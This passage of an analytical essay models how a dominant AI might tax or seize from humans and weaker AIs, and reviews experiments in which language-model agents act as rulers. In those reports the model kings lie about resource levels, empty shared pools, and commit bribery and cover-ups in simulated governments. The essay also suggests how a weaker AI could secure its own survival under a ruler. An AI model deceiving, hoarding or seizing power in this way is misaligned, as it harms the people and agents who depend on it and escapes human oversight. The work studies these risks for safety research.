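Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, an AI that taxes gives up 60 units this year to get 30 more in every later year, so it taxes if d is at least 60/90, or 0.67. If people can pay only 15, it gives up 85 units this year to get 5 more in every later year, so d must be at least 0.94.

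In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Taxes are useless to it because it won't be there to collect them again. Thompson's solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Humans produce only enough for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance, since nobody can steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

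Suppose the deal is worth 20 units to the AI on delivery, but the AI could get 12 now by ignoring humans and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. Humans then keep their promise, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. If the AI is less patient, it ignores them and they stay poor.

This protects only what people have yet to make, not what already exists, such as the land they live on or a satiable AI's computer. And in Thompson's game the AI can trade, steal or walk away, but it can't force anyone to work.

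### How patient would the ruler be?

Thompson expects a dominant AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. Olson argued that expecting a long rule similarly restrained kings. A king who expects to rule for only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, so subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king." Hereditary succession also helped them, because it gave the king a reason to care what happened after his reign.

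An AI that survives for a long time may still lose power early. If it has a 10% chance each year of losing power to a rival, its d is at most 0.9. On the numbers above, an AI with a d of 0.9 is patient enough to tax people who can pay 40 a year, but not those who can pay only 15.

A ruler's patience also depends on how fast it can grow. If it can turn 1 unit into 1.5 within a year, it should value a unit next year at only two thirds of a unit now, even if it expects to live forever. An AI that can grow faster than 50% a year would seize from people who pay a constant 40, and one that can grow faster than about 6% would seize from those who pay a constant 15. Rising taxes could make up for this, but satiable taxpayers have no reason to grow. A dominant AI's immortality will therefore protect these taxpayers less the faster AI progresses.

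Thompson also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by training them to care only about the short term, so that they would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. He thinks this could backfire, since a powerful but impatient AI would seize what people have rather than tax them. Both claims can be true, because short-sighted AIs may be less likely to become rulers but worse rulers if they do.

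### When the subjects are in the way

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his own condition implies that it could also occur if the AI has a better use for what humans occupy.

Suppose the ruler seizes their land, power stations and computers and can make 50 units a year from them. Then s is 50, and seizing brings in 100 the first year and 50 every year after that, while taxing never brings in more than 40 a year. By the formula, d would have to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, for taxing to be the better choice. That is impossible, so seizing brings in more however patient the ruler is. Even if the ruler could make only 35 a year from the seized resources, d would have to be at least 0.92.

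Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that T is greater than s. He argues that people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more, and that seizure might also destroy their capacity to produce. These reasons explain why the ruler would get less from its subjects afterwards, but they don't limit what it could make from their property without them.

In a footnote, he also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle behind the earlier example of the lawyer who hires an accountant. An AI might be better than people at making zinc, but it should leave that work to them if its computing power is worth more when used to design nanomachines.

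But the lawyer can't take over the accountant's body and use it to practice law, whereas an AI could take over another AI's computer and run a copy of itself there. Suppose the ruler can make 100 a year from a computer by designing nanomachines or 50 by managing a zinc works, while a subject makes 40 from the zinc works. The ruler shouldn't move its own computer from nanomachines to zinc. But if it takes the subject's computer and runs a copy of itself there, it gets at least 50, more than the 40 it could collect by taxing the subject at 100%.

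Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using horses as an example. The usual calculation of gains from trade assumes that everyone's labor continues to exist, but after cars arrived, feeding a horse enough hay to keep it alive wasn't always profitable. He adds that, to Europeans, the labor of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than their land.

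*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that whether comparative advantage helps people depends on what happens to them if they don't trade. In David Ricardo's original theory, England and Portugal both gain from trade compared with being left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to do the work it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on him. *On comparative advantage and AGI* similarly argues that there may always be some task humans should do to maximize total output, but the market may not pay them enough for it.

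Despite these objections, a dominant AI could still have a use for humans. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that even a very weak party can have something to offer; ants, for example, could clean pipes and crevices for us. Thompson's assumption is also plausible while AIs still depend on people to run mines and power stations. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that can employ both people and AIs, finds that human workers can remain cost-effective beside AIs that are better at every task. Their wages must be low enough to reflect the difference in productivity and the price of computing power, but high enough that people choose to work. As computing gets cheaper, there may be no wage that meets both conditions.

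### A satiable taxpayer

Suppose a satiable AI needs 10 units a year after tax and can produce up to 25. It produces just enough to be left with 10, so a higher tax makes it work more:

| Tax rate | Output | Tax paid | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 70% | 25, if it still works | 17.5 | 7.5 |

It can hand over at most 15 and still have enough. If it has to hand over more, it might accept partial success or stop working because 7.5 units are useless to it.

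Olson's subjects produce less as taxes rise, while a satiable agent produces more. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) notes that his model with Olson included only the discouraging effect of taxes. He adds a second effect, which is that people may work more to make up for what taxes take from them. A satiable agent shows only this second effect until it reaches its limit.

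The ruler then has no reason to be lenient. Thompson suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the promise would produce more. But if the ruler promised this agent a 20% rate, output would fall from 25 to 12.5. The agent wouldn't mind the 60% rate much, since it keeps 10 units at either rate, but it would lose the chance to build up savings or a guard of its own.

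A satiable agent may even be safer paying the higher rate. Suppose seizing everything would bring the ruler 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards. If the agent pays 10 a year, the ruler does better by seizing everything, however patient it is. If the agent pays 15 a year, a ruler with a discount factor of about 0.94 would keep the agent, so the agent should volunteer to pay more.

It should also own as little as possible. If the ruler could seize only 30 units, with the other numbers unchanged, a patience of 0.75 would be enough. This is another reason to rent equipment instead of buying it, at least if someone other than the ruler owns it.

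Whether the ruler would keep the agent depends mostly on who could replace it. Suppose the agent produces 25 units and spends 10 on its own goals, leaving 15 for the ruler. If the ruler could produce 25 units itself with the same hardware, it would gain 10 by replacing the agent. It would keep the agent only if it could produce fewer than 15 itself, so the agent must be at least two thirds more productive than the ruler, which would be difficult for a weaker AI.

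The gap is smaller if part of the 10 units covers things that any user of the hardware would need. If 5 of them are for electricity, the ruler would have to produce 20 to be left with 15, so the agent needs to be only a quarter more productive. Agents whose goals need almost nothing beyond what keeps them running would have the best chance. Yudkowsky's horses were at the same kind of disadvantage because they needed hay, and people would be at a greater one because they need food, homes and farmland.

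The tax must also cover what the ruler spends to collect it. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives didn't produce enough beyond their own food to support guards. If watching the satiable agent took 16 units a year, the ruler would not want it as a taxpayer. The ruler might then leave the agent alone or get rid of it.

An agent that has retired pays nothing, so even a patient ruler has no reason to tax it instead of seizing what it has. It can only hope that it owns too little to be worth the trouble. Thompson similarly assumes that the AI ignores people who produce only enough for themselves, because it has better uses for its time. But owning little compared with the ruler doesn't protect the agent unless taking the last few units would use up more than they are worth. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI which enclosed the Sun to collect its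 energy would lose less than a billionth of that energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault has no reason to hand over.

### Being spared and being protected

An enforcer has to stop others from robbing its subjects, as well as refrain from robbing them itself. Thompson's model barely covers this protection from others. In his third case, there are no other thieves, and taxation is "a kind of theft" for which humans get nothing in return. In his second case, each AI has a monopoly on theft in its own area, and nobody raids anyone else's. Only the first case includes an enforcer, a government strong enough to punish the AI, and this enforcement works only if the AI is not dominant.

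Olson's theory supports protection more directly. Feng fought bandits because he couldn't tax what they had stolen, and because people who fear robbery produce less. But this reasoning doesn't fully apply to a taxpayer that wants only a fixed amount. Suppose an agent needs 10 units a year after a 50% tax, so it produces 20. If thieves take 2 units a year, it has to produce 24 to end up with 10, and its tax rises from 10 to 12. The ruler gains 2 units from the theft and has no reason to stop it.

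At a 60% tax, the agent is already producing all it can. If thieves take 2 units, the ruler must either stop them or cut its tax from 15 to 13 to leave the agent with enough. Every theft now reduces the ruler's income, so the ruler will defend the agent's property as if it were the ruler's own. A satiable agent therefore gets the best protection from a ruler that takes everything above the agent's needs. By Olson's reasoning, such a ruler should also invest generously in the agent's productivity, because the ruler keeps the whole of any increase.

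This protection would cover the agent's ability to pay taxes rather than its goals. To a ruler with a patience of 0.95, a yearly payment of 15 is worth 300 units today, so the ruler might spend up to that much to save the agent from destruction. Once the agent retired, the ruler would spend nothing to protect it. The ruler also would not object to a thief who damaged only what the agent cared about and left the agent able to work.

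Subjects can't easily fill these gaps themselves. Azfar and McGuire consider a democratic local government under an autocrat that could tax its people to fund services such as law and order. They prove that it would choose to do neither, because the autocrat's tax is already so high that adding to it would cost people more in lost output than the services were worth. Satiable agents can also end up without such services, but because the tax leaves them nothing to spend. At a 50% rate, an agent working at full capacity would have 2.5 units a year beyond its own needs to put toward a shared guard, but at 60% it would have none.

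The agents also can't rely on the ruler's word, because no judge could hold it to a promise, as with Hobbes's sovereign. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property and contracts. In his account, secure rights came from places where no group could overpower the rest, such as England after its civil wars, so the leaders settled for a parliament and independent courts. Ten satiable agents that each paid a ruler 15 units a year would be moving away from that balance. They would pay 150 units in the first year alone, more than the 90 for a shared guard against their original rival.

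## Experiments with language-model agents under a ruler

Olson and Thompson worked out what a ruler should do if it calculates its own interest correctly. Since 2024, several research groups have had language models play rulers and subjects in simple games. These experiments give some evidence of what AI agents do in those positions. The researchers give each model a prompt with its role, the rules and recent events, and the model answers with an action.

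These experiments give some idea of when AI agents submit to a ruler, how much a model with unchecked power leaves for others, and whether institutions can restrain such a model. None of them tests whether a ruler can protect agents with limited goals from a stronger rival.

### Nine agents and a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would follow the path Hobbes described, from a war of all against all to a single sovereign. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, because GPT-4 was too slow for long simulations.

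Nine agents each start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each agent can farm, trade, rob another agent or donate. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The victim of a robbery can resist or submit. Strength has little effect on who wins a fight, since an agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with a strength of 0.5 only about 60% of the time.

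Submission is permanent. The superior may take any amount of the subordinate's land or food, and the subordinate may not resist. In return, the prompt tells the superior to protect its subordinates from outsiders. If the superior later submits to another agent, all its subordinates come under that agent too.

In all four runs with the standard settings, the nine agents ended up under one ruler, in one case by day 21. Dai and colleagues then varied the settings and used 85 runs to compare behavior before and after a ruler emerged. Robbery fell from 39.1% of all actions to 3.7%, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7% and offers to trade from 13.2% to 22.8%. Robberies that the victim resisted fell from 31.2% of actions to 1.0%.

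### How much the rules decided

The rules made a single ruler likely from the start. Nobody can leave a superior, so each submission permanently reduces the number of independent agents, and eight submissions leave one ruler. The prompts also instructed agents to submit after losing to the same robber many times, but not to a robber who had never beaten them. As long as agents keep robbing each other and remember their defeats, they will probably all end up under one agent. This resembles Hobbes's account of conquest more than his agreement among equals, because each agent submits to whoever is robbing it at the time.

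The rules also partly explain the drop in resistance, because they forbid subordinates to resist the ruler. The ruler had less reason to rob, too, because according to the prompts, robbing subordinates would not raise its social position, which every agent was instructed to value.

The rules allowed the ruler to rob its subjects every day, but it apparently did not. Nine agents each acted once a day, so the ruler took one ninth of all actions. The remaining robberies made up 3.7% of all actions, so even if the ruler committed all of them, it robbed someone on about one day in three.

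However, the study's measures count robberies without recording the amounts taken or the ruler's wealth. The software displayed each agent's land and food, but the published results don't include them, so a ruler that took nearly all the land in a few large robberies would look peaceful. A satiable subject would care more about how much it lost than how often it was robbed. It needs about 2 units of land to feed itself on an average day, so it could lose 8 of its original 10 units and still usually have enough to eat. The results don't show whether subjects kept those 2 units.

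The agents started with enough that hunger didn't force them to rob. On an average day, 10 units of land yield 5 units of food, five times what an agent eats. But the prompts described the agents as self-centered and eager for glory, and gave each a covetousness score. Changing the average covetousness or aggressiveness had no clear effect on the results. Researchers studying satiable agents may therefore need to do more than tell a model that its desires are small.

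Protection plays little part in the game, because the ruler cannot guard anyone and can punish a robber only by robbing it. Once all nine agents belong to the same group, no outsiders remain to guard against.

In some settings, a ruler emerged very late or not at all. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite, or never did, because they forgot their defeats and kept fighting until they ran out of resources. A ruler was also slow to emerge, or never did, when Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable answers. In one such setting, the agents only robbed and resisted.

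The second result doesn't fit a Hobbesian reading well. The researchers wrote the prompts so that the most probable answer would also be the most rational one, which suggests that the more rational agents were less willing to submit. They suggest that a lifetime of subjection may have seemed worse than continued fighting, or that the runs may have been too short. The game offered only permanent submission, so it can't show whether these agents would have accepted a ruler they could leave.

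### A king over a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) starts with the ruler already in power. Four copies of the same model share a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Ordinary agents can each take up to 30 units per round. Whatever is left doubles, up to 120, but if less than 12 is left, the pool is gone for good. A full pool therefore refills by the next round if the four take no more than 60 in total. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

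In the first version, all four agents are equals and choose at the same time. In the second, one of them is a boss, who sees what the others have taken and moves last, but still can't take more than 30. In the third, the boss is replaced by a king, who also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

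The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each figure comes from only five runs.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
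| Average fall compared with equals | | 53.3% | 76.7% | 86.7% |

Borah also tested five other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in every run as king, but in none when it could lie about the pool's size. DeepSeek V3.2 preserved it in 60% of runs under both kinds of king, and the other three never did. The word "king" doesn't seem to explain the results, since GPT-4o still always preserved the pool and GPT-4o mini still always destroyed it when Borah replaced the titles with neutral names.

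These kings offer no protection, since no outsider threatens the pool. They have no other work to do, so their subjects would be better off without them. The experiment therefore tests whether a powerful agent restrains itself, not whether it can enforce rules on others.

The king also can't confiscate what his subjects have already taken, so a satiable agent that needed 30 units once could take them in the first round and be secure. An agent that needed 9 units every round would still depend on the king's restraint.

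### Kings that ruined themselves

GPT-4o's restraint need not have been kindness. In one run, each of its three subjects took 12 units, which left 84, and the king took 15. His payoff for the round was

15/3 + 69/4 = 22.25

If the king had taken all 84 units, he would have received 28 immediately and nothing in later rounds. By taking 15 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the last, he could collect about 273. A king who cared only about his own total should therefore wait until the last round to take everything. In a game without a fixed end, the tax-or-seize condition from the previous section implies that he should keep taxing rather than seize everything, even if he valued a unit in the next round at only 21% of a unit now.

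GPT-4o's king behaved much like this. He took small amounts for eleven rounds and then about 75 units in the last one, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered because it was the final month. Such runs count as complete successes in the survival figures because no later round follows in which the pool could collapse. As Olson would have predicted, the subjects were safe only while the king could still gain from future rounds.

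GPT-5 did much worse as king than as boss. Under the king, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average, and all four agents together earned 185. The four earned 942, or about 235 each, when GPT-5 played the boss. Even if the king had kept the entire 185, it would have earned less than the average agent under the boss.

As a boss, GPT-5 took about 30 units in every round, the most the cap allowed, while its workers took about 9 each. The total of about 57 was just within the 60 that the pool could replace. The cap therefore kept the boss from depleting the pool, at least when the workers took moderate amounts. Across the six models in the table, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king.

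The models seemed to understand the problem when Borah tested them on it separately. All six chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab in at least 92% of the questions. GPT-4o mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, yet as king it destroyed the pool in the first round of every run. One possible reason is that the prompts give a formula for the current round's payoff but not for the total. Thompson's analysis assumes that an AI ruler will act on a correct calculation of its interests, but most of these models did not.

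When permitted to lie, the kings of the six models in the table misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, and five of the six models usually understated it. Understating the pool can make subjects take less and leave more for the king. Permission to lie had no statistically detectable effect on how long the pool lasted, but it gave the kings a larger share. Similarly, if an enforcer were the only one able to measure a rival's strength, it could exaggerate the threat and collect more than the guard required.

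### Human kings and other people's money

Borah took the design from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which 280 people played for real money in groups of four. Each group played only once, so a king had no future income to protect. For every $3 he took from the pool, he gained $1 and lost only 75 cents from his share of the remainder, so a purely selfish king would have taken everything.

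According to Borah, the 19 human kings in this version took $18.16 on average. The other three players could together take at most $90 of the $120, leaving at least $30 for each king, so the average king took less than he could have. In the first round of each model's games, GPT-4o's king took $17.40, o3's $12.60, GPT-5's $25.80 and GPT-4o mini's $72.60. GPT-4o's similarity to the human average may be a coincidence, since its king had eleven more rounds to play and the human kings had none.

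The experiment's other half is more relevant to property rights. There, each player starts with $10 of their own and decides how much to give to a group fund, which triples every gift. The king can then take whatever he likes from what the others' gifts produced. The possible payoffs are the same as before, and four gifts of $10 produce the same $120. But the 19 kings in this version, who were different people, took only 63 cents on average.

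This gives some support to the idea that ownership restrains even people who could take everything, but the king may instead have been returning a favor, because the other players had given their money to the fund. Cox and colleagues designed the two halves of the experiment partly to test a theory about this kind of reciprocity. If gratitude explains the difference, it would do little to protect a satiable AI that only wanted to keep what it had. Borah did not repeat this half of the experiment with language models.

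### Three governments and six models

Most models can't be trusted with a king's powers, so it matters whether institutions could restrain them. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models run three simulated governments, in which each agent plays an institution such as a treasury, parliament or court. The "communist" government has 21 agents, a concentrated executive and central planning. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labor council. The "federal" one has 28 and divides power among branches modeled on those of the United States. The researchers stress that these are stylized scenarios and that the results shouldn't be read as findings about real countries.

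A separate language model read 28,112 segments of the transcripts, looking for bribery, fraud, cover-ups and other abuses of power. A run counts as a failure if even one segment contains a sufficiently clear and serious case:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
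| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost every time. The conclusion holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Changing the government changes the failure rate by up to 57.5 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 70 for Claude, while switching between the two models under the same government changes it by at most 47.5.

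Across the whole table, however, the model matters more than the government. Failure rates averaged over the three governments range from 43% for Claude to 100% for the two largest Qwen models, while averages over the six models range only from 68% under the socialist government to 89% under the federal one. A good structure seems to help models that already behave fairly well and to do almost nothing for the rest.

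Even the differences for the better models are uncertain, because each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for GPT-5 mini's 30% under the socialist government, and about 47% to almost 100% for its 87.5% under the communist one. The judge also made mistakes. In a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of its accusations, and it missed about a quarter of the cases they found.

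The federal government's poor results are surprising, since it has the most elaborate checks and balances. It did no better on average than the communist one, and Claude failed twice as often under it. This may be because more institutions create more opportunities for abuse, and a single abuse makes a run count as a failure. The three governments differ in their economies and offices as well as in how they divide power, so the study can't show which feature made the socialist one safer.

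The researchers also tried simpler safeguards, such as a charter that bans bribes and collusion. They report that these reduced the risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe abuses. However, their table for comparing safeguards contains no scores.

No agent in this simulation has a sovereign's power. A referee program determines the result of each action and prevents agents from forcing one another to act. An official can take a bribe or hide a record, but a general cannot send troops to close the court. The study is therefore better evidence about how AI officials might behave inside a working state than about whether a state could restrain the AI that controls its weapons.

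### Elected leaders

Elections can also restrain a ruler, since voters can replace one who takes too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 8 or 20 agents that share a renewable resource for up to six rounds. After each harvest, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a limit, and the game ends if the stock runs too low. The agents run on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

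The prompts give some agents a personality. Altruistic agents put the group's harvest ahead of their own, prosocial ones want a large harvest for the group, individualistic ones want a large harvest for themselves, and competitive ones also want the others to get less. In groups with elections, four such agents propose policies each round and the remaining agents vote, but nobody has to follow the winning policy. Only the winner sees how much everyone harvested, and it reports to the group.

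Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without a leader and lasted 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with one permanent leader and lasted about 35% longer.

The average for permanent leaders combines very different results. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest did best under a permanent prosocial leader, with a total harvest of 221 units over 5.8 rounds. Groups with elected leaders averaged 179 units over 4.5 rounds, and groups with no leader averaged 118 units over 1.9 rounds. Groups with a permanent competitive leader did worse than those with no leader, harvesting 101 units over 1.1 rounds.

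Elections helped mainly by keeping bad candidates out of office. The agents usually voted for prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. Agents that don't know what kind of ruler they would get should therefore prefer elections. But satiable AIs might do better with a permanent enforcer if they could reliably inspect its goals before accepting it.

Elections did little good in one of the harder settings. When Faulkner and colleagues allowed the GPT-4o agents to deceive each other and made three of the four candidates individualistic or competitive, groups lasted only 1.8 rounds, slightly less than groups without a leader. The voters weren't necessarily to blame, because candidates kept harvesting even if they lost, and nobody could stop them from emptying the stock. In these groups, competitive candidates took about 24 units per round, while prosocial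 ones took about 5.

This also complicates the comparison between elected and permanent leaders. A group of eight with elections contains four agents with assigned personalities, while a group with a permanent leader contains one. Some of the difference between the two may come from the personalities of the other agents harvesting.

### Limits that the software enforces

The cap in Borah's experiment is the clearest evidence that an institution can compensate for a model's bad behavior. It raised GPT-5's survival rate from 0% to 100%, but only delayed GPT-4o mini's collapse from the first round to about the fourth. Neither model could exceed the cap, because the program rejected any larger number. Similarly, an elected leader who loses a vote leaves office automatically, and the referee in the simulated governments blocks every attempt at coercion.

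The software is thus a perfect enforcer that has power over the ruler, uses none of the agents' resources and has no interests of its own. Without it, a protector with 90 units of force might ignore its cap or refuse to leave office. To make it obey, the agents would then need Hobbes's still greater power or enough strength of their own.

A better test would need agents with limited goals, an outside threat and an enforcer that is free to expand. It could start from Borah's game. Suppose each of the three subjects needs 12 units a round and gains nothing from more, so together they take 36 and leave 84 in the pool. A raider takes 30 units from the pool each round unless the king spends 6 on guards.

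With guards, 78 units remain. The king can take 18 and leave 60, which doubles to a full pool of 120, and his payoff is 18/3 + 60/4 = 21. Without guards, only 54 units remain. Even if he takes nothing, the next round starts with only 108, and his payoff is 13.5. A king who wanted only a high total payoff would have reason to protect the pool, and his subjects would have some reason to want a king.

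The king should also be able to spend units on lasting strength, which he could use against the raider or to override any limit on what he takes. The raider would have to grow at different speeds in different runs, and nobody should know in advance which round is the last. The researchers would first have to check that the supposedly satiable agents stop at 12 units, since the covetousness scores in *Artificial Leviathan* had so little effect. They could then measure how often the subjects get their 12 units, and how much strength the king keeps adding after the raider stops growing.
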